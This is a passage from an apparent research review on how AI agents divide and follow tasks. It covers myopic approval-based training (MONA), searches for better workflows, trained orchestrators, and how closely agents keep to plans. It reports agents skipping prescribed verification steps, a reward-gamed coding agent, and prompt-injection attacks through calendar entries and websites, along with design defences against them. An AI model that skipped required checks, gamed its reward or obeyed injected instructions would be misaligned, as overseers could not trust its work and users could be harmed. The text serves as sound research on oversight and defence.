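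Results can also influence approval after a delay. Suppose an overseer notices that one style of research plan tended to get good ratings in last month's finished projects, and starts to favour it. She still scores each new plan before the run. But if that style did well because it led to sources that agree with the reader, her approval now rewards the same bias. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025), in *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, rule out approval that depends on the real consequences of the agent's actions, including step rewards that developers work out backwards from outcomes. Read strictly, this would also rule out using what the overseer learned from past projects. That would be a considerable loss, since people usually learn to judge plans by seeing how they turn out.

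The rule can be relaxed slightly. In the comments on that post, one author recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate effect of each action, which helps her notice that a click opened the wrong page. The timing also matters for products that save users' reactions for training. A developer could use a click on "start" as approval in MONA's sense because it comes before the result, but could not use a rating of the finished report that way.

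### Can a system limited to approved steps compete?

Byrnes accepts that this kind of training solves the narrow problem it addresses, because it never rewards an AI for gaining money or influence in the world. But he doubts that such an AI could get much done. He calls the lost capability an "alignment tax" and expects it to be very high for advanced systems, although it may be zero or even negative for current ones.

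Byrnes argues that the overseer has to supply all the direction, because the agent cares only how its next step would look to her, not whether the project gets finished. Suppose an AI that is designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but the overseer has to be able to tell which of a thousand similar, reasonable proposals would advance the design. For that she would need much of the context that the agent has built up, and in the extreme case she would have to redo the project herself. Byrnes thinks steps taken to gather information would be especially affected, because the reasons for them are often hard to explain. He also cites move 37 in the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a winning idea that looked like a mistake to experts.

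Farquhar and colleagues concede the last point. They say that MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, and that MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training. One of them later said he had forgotten Byrnes's post when they published, but the paper does offer an answer to him. Suppose the approval for each action equals the value of the position it leads to if a human expert takes over from there. An agent that always picks the action with the highest total of immediate reward and approval will then do at least as well as the expert, because at every step it either matches the expert's choice or improves on it. An overseer who can recognise a good step can therefore train an agent to do better than she would.

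Byrnes disputes that proviso. The proof requires the overseer to value the available steps correctly throughout the project, and the overseer in his aeroplane example can't. Farquhar and colleagues reply that approval can involve a great deal of work, even entire research projects, because training does not have to happen in real time. The agent can also explain its proposals. Byrnes agrees that thorough audits would reduce the tax but doubts that they would eliminate it, and he worries that his objections may have good answers he has missed. The experiments can't settle this because they involved either two steps or a tiny grid. Heath's 11.9% is in the direction Byrnes would predict, but the runs were too short for it to be strong evidence.

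Lower measured reward is a real loss only if the reward measures the right thing. In the programming task the reward did not, and the agent with the higher score wrote worse code. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for cases where people can trust neither the outcome measure nor their ability to judge the steps that ordinary training would produce. In 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time because they thought better monitoring would usually be enough.

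Byrnes's difficulty should be smaller when the overseer reviews a plan at the start of a task than when she reviews an email halfway through it, because at the start the agent has not yet learned anything from the task that she has missed. The difficulty returns when the agent finds something unexpected during the run and asks her to approve a change of plan.

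## The case for structure that the system learns

An agent that learned in training how to divide its work can change its plan during a run without asking anyone to approve the new one. That saves time, but the main argument for learned structure is that it eventually performs better. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from the history of artificial intelligence that general methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge of the problem.

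Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, gives four examples. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Two decades later, Go programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves beat approaches built on human knowledge of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later outperformed them with even less human knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and simple shapes.

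Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed. If it were fixed, adding their own knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. He accepts that this always helps in the short term, but argues that it later holds the system back, because the knowledge doesn't grow as computation does and it complicates the methods that could use the extra computation. He concludes that developers should build in only the means of discovering structure, and let search and learning find the structure itself.

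A workflow is built-in knowledge in this sense. It contains the steps its authors thought of and is designed around the weaknesses of the models they had. For example, OpenAI's rule for summarising books would still split a book into parts for a model that could read all of it at once.

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, extend Sutton's argument to workflows, which he did not discuss, and expect learned designs to replace the ones people write. Their method leaves a program behind, whereas a model trained to delegate leaves only a record of the subtasks it assigned, and a model trained only on results leaves at most a written chain of thought.

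### Searching for a better program

Workflow search treats the decomposition as something to optimise. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, write the goal as

$$W^*=\arg\max_{W\in\mathcal{S}} G(W,T)$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of workflows the search can express, and $G$ is a function that scores a workflow $W$ on the task. The candidates are programs, so they can contain loops, branches and any number of calls to a language model. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes a cycle that several of these methods share. A model writes a new candidate based on earlier ones and their scores, then the system tests it on example tasks and adds it to an archive with its score.

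Hu and colleagues call their version Meta Agent Search. The archive can start with agents that people designed. GPT-4 then describes an idea for a new agent, writes it as code and reviews it twice to check that it is novel. If the code fails during testing, GPT-4 can try up to five times to repair it. In a search on ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids, the third round produced an agent that wrote several solutions, refined them and combined the best. Later rounds introduced varied feedback, simulated experts and simulated human comments, and the best agent combined all of these.

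The gains were large on two of four further benchmarks. With GPT-3.5 carrying out the steps, the discovered agents scored 79.4 on reading comprehension, compared with 65.8 for the best of seven hand-designed agents. On mathematics they scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0%. On science questions and a broad test of knowledge, the gains were under 4 points and the margins of error overlapped. A search that could change only the prompt's wording reached 30.6% on mathematics, so most of the gain there came from the rest of the design.

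AFlow keeps its candidates in a tree, where each node is a complete workflow and each branch is a single change. The search starts from an almost empty workflow. It picks one of $n$ candidates to develop further with probability

$$P(i)=\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{\exp(\alpha(s_i-s_{\max}))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(\alpha(s_j-s_{\max}))}$$

where $s_i$ is the candidate's score and $s_{\max}$ is the best score so far. The first term, with $\lambda=0.2$, gives every candidate some chance, including the empty workflow. The second favours high scores, and $\alpha=0.4$ sets how strongly. A language model then makes one change, such as adding a step or rewording a prompt, after reading a log of earlier changes and their effects. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the sample tasks and records whether the change helped. Many changes don't. In a search on school mathematics problems,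 one added a reviewer that altered answers without any further reasoning, and another rephrased the problems in a way that overemphasised discounts.

The workflows AFlow found averaged 80.3 across six benchmarks in question answering, coding and mathematics, against 76.0 for the best method designed by people. Zhang and colleagues report this 4.3-point difference as a relative improvement of 5.7%. The largest gain, from 73.6 to 83.4, was on a set of short programming problems. The workflow found there was close to ones people had already written for coding, in which the model generates tests and runs them. The hand-written methods in the comparison were all general-purpose, so part of the gain may come from using a workflow made for the task.

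AFlow's designers also gave the search ready-made steps for reviewing, testing and combining answers. Without these steps, AFlow still scored 93.1% on the school mathematics problems, against 93.5% with them and 92.8% for the best hand-written method. Without the ready-made steps, the search also found that combining several answers helps, which is the kind of result Sutton would predict.

In the same study, agents produced by Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2, below the 72.8 that the model scored when it answered each question directly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an inefficient search. They were promoting a competing method and used a newer model to carry out the steps, so their result does not refute the original gains. It does suggest that a search can produce a workflow that performs worse than using none.

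*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) describes an AFlow search that an outside team ran with the recommended settings. The search cost about $44 and returned a Python script that drafts a solution, refines it and then checks it for essential tools. At that price, a developer could repeat the search for each new model, which may be necessary because learned workflows can also become outdated. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7 with the workflow AFlow found for it, but 90.8 with one found for another model. The best general-purpose method scored 91.6.

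### Training a model to delegate

Workflow search chooses the program before the real task arrives, whereas Moonshot AI trained a model to divide each task when it receives it. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's technical report, describes Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator creates subagents and gives them subtasks to work on at the same time. According to Moonshot's announcement, a swarm can have up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls. Nobody defines the subagents' roles in advance, so the orchestrator might create a physics researcher and a fact checker for one question and different roles for the next.

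Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treated their reports much like search results, as information for the orchestrator to respond to. Training the orchestrator and subagents together would have made it hard to assign credit, because the final answer can be correct despite a subagent's mistakes or wrong even when some subagents did well.

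Moonshot let the orchestrator decide how to divide each task, but designed the training to encourage delegation. The reward depended mainly on the final result. Moonshot added a bonus for creating subagents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself. A second bonus rewarded finished subtasks, because the orchestrator could otherwise earn the first by creating subagents with nothing useful to do. Both bonuses shrank to zero during training. Moonshot also chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits. It measured a run's length by counting only the slowest subagent at each stage, so the orchestrator gained most by dividing the work evenly.

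On WideSearch, which tests gathering many pieces of information, the swarm scored 79.0, against 72.7 for K2.5 as a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times as fast. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, the swarm scored 78.4 and the single agent 60.6. But the single agent reached 74.9, closing four fifths of the gap, once Moonshot added a fixed, written rule for discarding old material from an overlong context.

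Both comparisons are with a single agent, so they measure the value of having many agents more than the value of learning to direct them. A hand-written program that split the same searches among the same subagents might have done as well. *SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test, compares different models as orchestrators. K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Evidence from other companies is scarce. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, K2.5 is the only industrial system whose developer has disclosed training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning.

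Training can shape how a model working alone divides a task, even if the model never writes a list of subtasks. Moonshot rewarded K2.5 mainly for correct answers on reasoning problems that a program could grade, and the model learned for itself when to plan, calculate or check its work. Some of these steps may appear in the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers, but rewarding the answer does not require any particular step to appear there.

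Moonshot's work on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, shows how readily training can change these steps. Moonshot alternated ordinary training with phases in which overlong answers received no reward on problems the model could already solve fairly reliably. The model's outputs became 25% to 30% shorter with almost no loss of performance, and repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer. This is a good result if the checks were redundant, but anyone who relied on reading them would have less information.

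### Software repair, from pipeline to thin scaffold

Software repair offers a test of Sutton's prediction, because researchers have tried both fixed pipelines and free agents on it. In the SWE-bench benchmarks, a system receives a project's code and a real bug report or feature request, and has to change the code to resolve it. By 2024 many groups were building agents that chose their own actions, sometimes over 30 or 40 turns. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether this was necessary and built *Agentless*, a pipeline in which the model never decides what to do next.

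The pipeline has three phases. The first locates the fault. The pipeline shows the model a tree of the project's files, asks which ones look suspicious, and adds files whose text resembles the bug report. The model then narrows the selection to classes and functions, and finally to the places that need editing. In the second phase, the model writes several candidate patches. In the third, it writes tests that reproduce the fault, and the pipeline runs one of these along with the project's existing tests, ranks the patches and submits the best.

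Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, at a reported cost of $0.70. No open-source agent had done better, and OpenAI adopted the pipeline to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1. Xia and colleagues attributed its advantage to the weaknesses of the models. They argued that agents misused their tools, explored unhelpfully and let one wrong step affect everything after it, and that the pipeline helped by not leaving those decisions to them. Sutton would expect this kind of advantage to disappear as models improve.

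By early 2026, developers were reporting much higher scores with much less structure. Moonshot gave K2.5 a command line, a few tools for creating, viewing and editing files, a way to submit the result, and instructions written for the benchmark. This scaffold, as the software around a model is often called, left the order of work to the model. K2.5 solved 76.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, averaged over five runs, and it scored best in a mode without extended reasoning before each answer. Moonshot's report also lists published scores of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80.0% for GPT-5.2, both released in late 2025.

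These scores are not comparable with Agentless's 32%, because SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified contain different selections of problems. Both benchmarks also have faults. In Lite, Xia and colleagues found that 4.3% of the problem descriptions contained the exact fix, 10% lacked critical information and 5% suggested a misleading solution.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to provide a cleaner set of problems, but in February 2026 it published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Of 138 problems that models often failed, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Because prior exposure raises scores and bad tests lower them, a difference of a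 few points between two systems means very little. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, K2.5 scored 50.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%.

### Better models or freer structure

Even a perfect benchmark would not show that thinner scaffolds caused the improvement, because the models changed at the same time. To isolate the effect of structure, researchers would have to test a fixed pipeline and a free agent with the same model on the same problems. Agentless's 2024 result and K2.5's 2026 result differ in model, problems and scaffold.

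Hu and colleagues' work on ARC comes closer, though its puzzles are much simpler than software repair. They took three agents that the search had found with GPT-3.5 and ran them, along with five hand-designed agents, on four models. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by the simplest hand-designed agent, which only writes out its reasoning, and by the best agent of each type:

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
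|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 17.7 | 25.3 |
| Best hand-designed | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Best found by search | 13.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

Replacing the best hand-designed agent with the best discovered one added between 3 and 14 points, depending on the model. Replacing GPT-3.5 with Claude Sonnet added 19 points with the simplest agent and more than 30 with the best ones. Even with margins of error as wide as 9 points, the choice of model clearly mattered more than the choice of design, though design still mattered with the strongest model.

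The best design also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 did best with a complicated system of feedback, while the stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was worse at evaluating and refining its own answers and needed the extra support. If so, part of a scaffold compensates for a model's weaknesses, and developers can remove that part once models no longer have those weaknesses.

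AFlow's results on HumanEval fit this explanation, but the evidence is weak. The workflow found for GPT-4o-mini raised that model's score by 7.7 points over a plain request, but raised GPT-4o's by only 2.3, from 93.9 to 96.2. The smaller gain is weak evidence because a model that already scores 93.9 has little room to improve. Structure can also be a cheap substitute for a better model. On some tasks, smaller models with AFlow's workflows outperformed GPT-4o at 4.55% of its running cost.

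### Tasks without a score

People who prefer written structure can accept these results and still object that they come from tasks somebody can score. A chess game has a winner, speech recognition has a correct transcript, and a software project has tests. Workflow search cannot begin without the function $G$. Zhang and colleagues limit AFlow to reasoning tasks with numerical scores. Hu and colleagues tested only questions that take a single step to answer, and they say that tasks with subjective answers will need new methods of evaluation. More computation can find better ways to raise a score, but the long-range forecasts and policy decisions that concerned Ought cannot be scored promptly.

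A developer could have a model supply the missing score. Moonshot does this for open-ended tasks, using models that grade qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance. It uses several sets of criteria so that exploiting any one of them is less rewarding. But training then favours whatever the grader scores highly, which is Ought's original worry about proxies. Moonshot had a simple version of this problem with its bonus for creating subagents. It could tell useful delegation from padding, so it added the second bonus. Padding might be much harder to recognise in a policy analysis.

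Researchers could also learn a structure on tasks with scores and then use it on tasks without them. Results from Hu and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. Agents discovered on mathematics questions scored up to 71.9 on reading comprehension, compared with 65.8 for the best hand-designed agent and 79.4 for agents discovered on reading comprehension itself. On the broad test of knowledge, they did no better than the hand-designed agents, within the margin of error. But as with Ought's repaired workflows, researchers can't confirm that the structure transfers to a task unless they can score the results.

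The objection also limits what its supporters can claim, because if nobody can score the results of a policy analysis, they can't use those results to show that the hand-written workflow is better. The people who wrote the workflow can at least give reasons for each step and let others dispute them, whereas a search keeps a step only because it raised a score on other tasks.

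## Whether a run follows the structure it was given

Understanding a workflow or approving a plan gives people reason to trust the result only if the run follows the steps. How often runs follow them depends partly on whether the steps are advisory, appearing only in the prompt, or enforced by software outside the model.

Coding agents usually work with an advisory structure. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. Its standard prompt lists four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Nothing makes the model follow them. Liu and colleagues scored each run's compliance as

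$$PC=(PPC\cdot POC\cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

Here $PPC$ is the share of the planned phases that appear in the run, $POC$ is the share that first appear in the right order, and $PPF$ falls below 1 if the run contains phases that aren't in the plan. In one run that didn't fix its bug, the agent wrote its test before looking at the code. The other phases came in the right order, so $POC$ was 3/4. In another run that also left its bug unfixed, the agent went straight from reading the code to patching it and then submitted the result, so $PPC$ was 1/2.

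The four models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the plan's order but did a lot that wasn't in it. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped or reordered phases, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. Compliance was on average 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro than on the easier SWE-bench Verified.

Compliance was higher in runs that fixed the bug, but this could be because easy bugs make both compliance and success more likely. The experiments that changed the prompt are better evidence of the plan's effect. Removing the plan lowered the success rate, while repeating it every five steps reduced violations and raised the success rate. A poor plan was worse than no plan. Even adding sensible phases near the start, such as running the project's existing tests, could make results worse. So a plan in the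 prompt influences the agent, but an overseer can't assume the agent followed it.

### The same procedure, whole or one step at a time

Schabert and Peters compared advisory and enforced versions of the same human-authored workflows. They used SOP-Bench, a collection of procedures that experts wrote for jobs such as classifying dangerous goods, admitting patients and verifying business customers. Each task has a known correct answer and a set of tools that return prepared results. Schabert and Peters first rewrote the procedures to specify the tool for each step, the thresholds for each decision and how to handle unusual cases.

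In the advisory condition, the model received the whole procedure in its prompt. In the enforced condition, a server gave it one step, waited for it to report the step complete, and released the next. Four models attempted each task once under each condition, for a total of 15,475 trials across 13 domains. Three of the models were large, and the fourth, Ministral 3 8B, was small and cheap.

To measure adherence, Schabert and Peters compared the set of tools a run called, $C$, with the set they expected for that task, $N$. They counted the run as adherent if

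$$\frac{|C\cap N|}{|N|}\ge 0.5$$

The adherence figures exclude one domain because its procedure branches too widely for this threshold to work. For the other 12, the table shows results with the whole procedure in the prompt and then with one step at a time. The last column includes correct answers from runs that were not adherent.

| Model | Adherent runs | Adherent runs with a correct answer | Change in all correct answers |
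|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Ministral gained 6.5 points in correct answers reached by following the procedure. About two thirds of that gain replaced answers it had previously got right without following the procedure, so its total correct answers rose by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. The three larger models all gave fewer correct answers in total, and those drops were too large to attribute to chance.

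The larger models lost accuracy partly because they could take fewer shortcuts, in which a model reaches the correct answer without adhering to the procedure. With the whole procedure in the prompt, between 2.1% and 4.5% of trials were shortcuts. Releasing one step at a time cut this to 0.2% or 0.3%. The problem was worst in business customer verification, where shortcuts produced between 31% and 49% of correct answers, depending on the model. Schabert and Peters say in their introduction that these runs used none of the prescribed verification tools, but their measure includes any run that used fewer than half of them.

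In that domain, the server reduced the share of shortcuts among correct answers to 8% for Ministral and to zero for the others. But it did not always increase the number of correct answers from adherent runs. With the prompt, DeepSeek got 73 of 90 tasks right, 37 in adherent runs and 36 by shortcut. With the server it got 35 right, all in adherent runs. Kimi's total also fell, from 71 to 54, but its correct answers from adherent runs rose from 37 to 54. A bank that must prove it checked each customer would probably accept fewer correct answers in exchange for that increase, though someone who only needs the answer might not.

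Enforcement helped most where models had largely ignored the procedure. In a domain about detecting faked traffic, the share of trials in which DeepSeek both followed the procedure and got the correct result rose from 9% to 68%. The biggest losses were in procedures with many branches, where a model needs to look ahead. Video classification scores fell by an average of 21.6 points across the four models. These single-domain figures are only a rough guide, since they rest on as few as 30 tasks each.

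Enforcement also made the larger models somewhat more predictable. For DeepSeek, the share of adherent runs that used the most common sequence of tools rose from 65% to 78%. But Ministral's paths varied more with the server than without it. The server also made each trial two to three times as expensive, because the model had to process the growing conversation again at every step.

### How much of the gain the design explains

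A model that receives step five only after reporting step four complete can't easily jump to an answer. Shortcuts therefore nearly disappeared partly because of the design, as Schabert and Peters acknowledge.

The threshold for adherence is also lenient. If a run must call every expected tool, adherence is lower with the server than with the prompt for two models, GLM (84% against 87%) and Kimi (83% against 89%). Schabert and Peters argue that nobody can apply this stricter test fairly, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task requires. If they infer the list from successful runs with the prompt, the server looks worse, and vice versa. It is therefore unclear whether the server made the more capable models follow the procedure more completely. The measure also ignores the order of the calls, their inputs, and whether the model used the results.

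Some of the accuracy results depend on how domains are weighted and which ones are included. GLM's loss of 2.9 points among adherent runs becomes a gain of 0.8 if each domain counts equally. DeepSeek gains 5.0 points instead of 0.4 if the analysis leaves out two branching domains, whose expected tools Schabert and Peters inferred from successful runs with the prompt.

The two conditions differed in more than enforcement. The server gave shorter instructions, with some extra guidance at each step, such as to treat an empty tool result as a success. The procedures may also have suited the server better, because Schabert and Peters had corrected them using records of server runs on the same tasks they later reported. To isolate the effect of enforcement, they suggest testing a version that shows the model one step at a time but lets it request any step.

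Making the procedures more precise improved accuracy more than enforcing them did. When Schabert and Peters put their more precise version in DeepSeek's prompt, the model's accuracy rose from 61% to 83%. But the share of its correct answers that came from shortcuts also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%, because the added detail let the model infer some answers without using the tools. Engineers who write a more precise procedure may therefore have more need to enforce it, if they care that the checks are done as well as that the answer is correct.

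### Plans that the agent wrote itself

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent follows a plan more closely if it wrote the plan itself. The study used three models and four benchmarks: household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld), two sets of tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena), and SWE-bench Verified. No person approved the plans. In the advisory condition, the model declared what kind of plan it would use and wrote one, which an ordinary ReAct agent then received as part of its instructions. A program counted the plan as followed if it could match every checkable step to an action in the declared order, even if there were extra actions in between.

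Agents mostly did not keep to their plans. On three of the benchmarks, 12% to 45% of runs preserved the plan, and on WebArena, 42% to 68% did. The abstract gives the first range as 22% to 45%, but the detailed results include a figure of 12.1% for Gemma on SWE-bench Verified.

Agents followed longer plans much less often. Depending on the model, agents on ALFWorld followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none with eight or more. Some of this decline is automatic, because a longer plan has more steps to miss. An agent with an independent 85% chance of following each step would follow 44% of five-step plans and 20% of ten-step plans. The drop on ALFWorld was steeper than that, though tasks with longer plans were probably also harder.

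The exact percentages are not very reliable. When two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, they agreed on only 71, and the program agreed with them about as poorly. The program also counted sensible changes as failures. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek and Qwen usually declared a "sequential" plan, which by definition allows the agent to revise later steps as it learns more, but the program compared the run with the original list. An overseer who had approved that list would still want to know that the agent had changed it.

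Oota and colleagues then enforced the declared structure with four executors, one for each kind of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list that never changes. A sequential plan allows revision after each step. For a hierarchical plan, an orchestrator divides the task into subgoals and hands them to workers. For a search, the agent writes several competing plans, carries out each from a fresh start, and lets a judge model pick the best run. The table gives the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek-V4 completed:

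| Benchmark | No plan | Plan as advice | Declared kind, enforced | Fixed list, enforced | Best single kind, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 55.6 | 91.8 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 37.2 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 58.0 (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.7 (search) |

The abstract reports that success on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92%. The first figure is for advisory plans and the second is for using search on every task, a choice the researchers could identify only after testing all four kinds of plan. When software enforced the kind of plan the model had declared, success reached 72%, which is still a large gain, but the same arrangement made little difference on WebArena.

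Search also had more attempts at each task, about three on average. The extra attempts don't explain its whole advantage on ALFWorld, where three ordinary runs with the same judge reached only 52.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, three ordinary runs did slightly better than search, so the extra attempts explain all of its advantage there.

The enforced fixed list most closely matches an approved plan that software carries out exactly, and its results are unimpressive. Compared with using a plan as advice, it raised DeepSeek's score by 7.6 points on ALFWorld and about one point on two other benchmarks, but lowered it by 10 points on WebArena. Gemma's ALFWorld score rose far more, from 15.3% to 51.5%, while Qwen's rose by one point. DeepSeek's largest gains on ALFWorld came from executors that could divide the task further or compare alternative plans, which also made more model calls. The experiment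 is therefore good evidence for building better executors, but much weaker evidence for holding an agent to a list of steps.

The software could enforce the order of a plan's steps, but a run could still end before the plan was complete. Each agent could take at most 24 actions. With the fixed list, the three models completed the whole plan on 54% to 73% of ALFWorld tasks, but on only 3% to 9% of Mind2Web tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek completed 1% of its fixed plans but fixed 37% of the bugs, so nearly all of its successful runs left part of the plan undone.

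The models were also poor at choosing among the kinds of plan. Oota and colleagues compared each model's choices with the same choices shuffled randomly among the tasks. The real choices changed the success rate by −2.5 to +0.9 points, and no difference was statistically significant. Letting the model reason for longer before choosing did not reliably help. Showing it examples of tasks and the kinds of plan that suited them often helped, and in one case raised DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld from 66% to 81%.

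However, choosing the best kind of plan for each task may not matter much. Trying the best single kind three times did about as well as trying all four kinds once each and counting any success. This suggests that engineers could choose one kind of plan for a whole class of tasks and let the model fill in the steps.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

Security is a stronger reason to enforce the structure. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a calendar entry. An agent that chooses each action after reading the latest result may obey those instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes designs that limit the damage even when an attacker deceives the model.

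One of these designs is called plan-then-execute. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Before it opens the calendar, the model commits to reading today's entries and then writing an email to her boss. The software allows only those two actions, with that recipient. If a calendar entry contains an instruction to forward private files to a stranger, the assistant can't comply, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack, because the plan has no such step.

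The plan can also be a program that the model writes before any untrusted text arrives. The program can call tools, as well as other models to process the text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite CaMeL, a 2025 framework by Debenedetti and colleagues, as an example.

Hidden instructions can still corrupt the information that passes between the steps. In the calendar example, the attacker can't change the recipient but can rewrite the whole email. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe an agent that finds a company report online, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. Whoever controls the website could use the agent to send the executive a phishing message while it still followed every step of its plan.

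Developers can reduce this risk by restricting what each step may pass on. When an agent collects invoices from a folder, a separate model with no access to tools can read each file and return only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then cause little harm beyond being included by mistake. Software can also give each step only the tools it needs, so that an agent can't send an email while it adds up costs.

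None of this protects against malicious instructions in the user's request. A user might paste in text from a malicious website without noticing the instructions in it. The model reads that text before it writes the plan, so the attacker can influence the steps that the software then enforces.

The protection also lasts only as long as the plan stays fixed. If the model revises the plan after reading a web page, the page can influence the new steps. But Del Rosario and colleagues note that a fixed plan is a problem if it is flawed and the system can't make a new one. DeepSeek's loss of 10 points on WebArena suggests that a fixed plan may also hurt performance on tasks where the agent has to adapt to what it finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they accept this kind of loss and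 deliberately limit what an agent can do.

### What enforcement guarantees about any plan

Software can control the order of the steps and the tools available at each one, wherever the structure came from. If the plan was fixed before the agent read any untrusted text, that text can't add a step. These guarantees all concern whether a run follows its structure.

They do not cover how well the model performs each step. Schabert and Peters' server went to the next step when the model reported the current one complete, and it could not check whether the model had understood the tool's output.

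Enforcement can't fix a faulty procedure either. Schabert and Peters excluded a fourteenth domain, on warehouse inspections, because one of its tools was broken. The tool was supposed to check whether a barcode matched an order, but it checked whether the order number was even, and gave the wrong result in 62 of 150 cases. With the server, DeepSeek followed the procedure faithfully and got 45% of the tasks right. With the procedure in its prompt, it got 57% right, because it ignored the tool and read the relevant value from the input data. Freedom to depart from a procedure can protect against faults in it, but an overseer can't count on the model to use that freedom well.

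In such cases, enforcement makes the fault easier to find. In early runs on customer complaints, accuracy was 14 points lower with the server than with the prompt. The step records showed that the question of whether to escalate a complaint came before the question of whether someone had already resolved it. An automated tool corrected the order in under a minute, which reduced the gap to 4 points.

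Enforcing the order of steps also doesn't guarantee that each step is rewarded for its own result, since developers can run the steps in a fixed order and still train each one on the final result. If an agent's way of dividing tasks exists only in its weights, software can't enforce it until someone, or the agent itself, writes the steps down.

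## Whether an approver can tell a sound plan from a flawed one

Software that enforces a plan will carry it out even if it is flawed. If a model drafts the plan, the approver has to catch any flaws before the run, using the request, the list of steps and what she already knows. In tests so far, people have been poor at this, and models have been better in some ways but far from reliable.

### People with an edit button

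*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the most direct test of people. The researchers recruited 347 people online to each do six everyday tasks with an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, and analysed 248 after excluding those who failed attention checks and a few outliers. The assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps, and software then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment, so no real money moved. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. About half the participants could reword, add, delete or split steps, while the rest had to take the plan as it was. Separately, about half could check and correct each action during the run, which made four groups in all.

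Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. He and colleagues scored the plans from 1 to 5. They counted trust as well placed if someone trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored less. The table shows the range across groups, and the arrows compare the groups that could not edit with those that could:

| Task | Well-placed trust | Plan score | Correct results |
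|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 11–27% | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% → 10–13% |
| Pay a credit card bill (flawed plan) | 11–21% | 3.0 → 2.9 | 72–78% → 66–75% |
| Book a TV repair (flawed plan) | 3–10% | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% → 36–52% |
| Set alarms (good plan) | 80–97% | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% → 75–82% |
| Book flights (good plan) | 82–90% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% → 90–92% |
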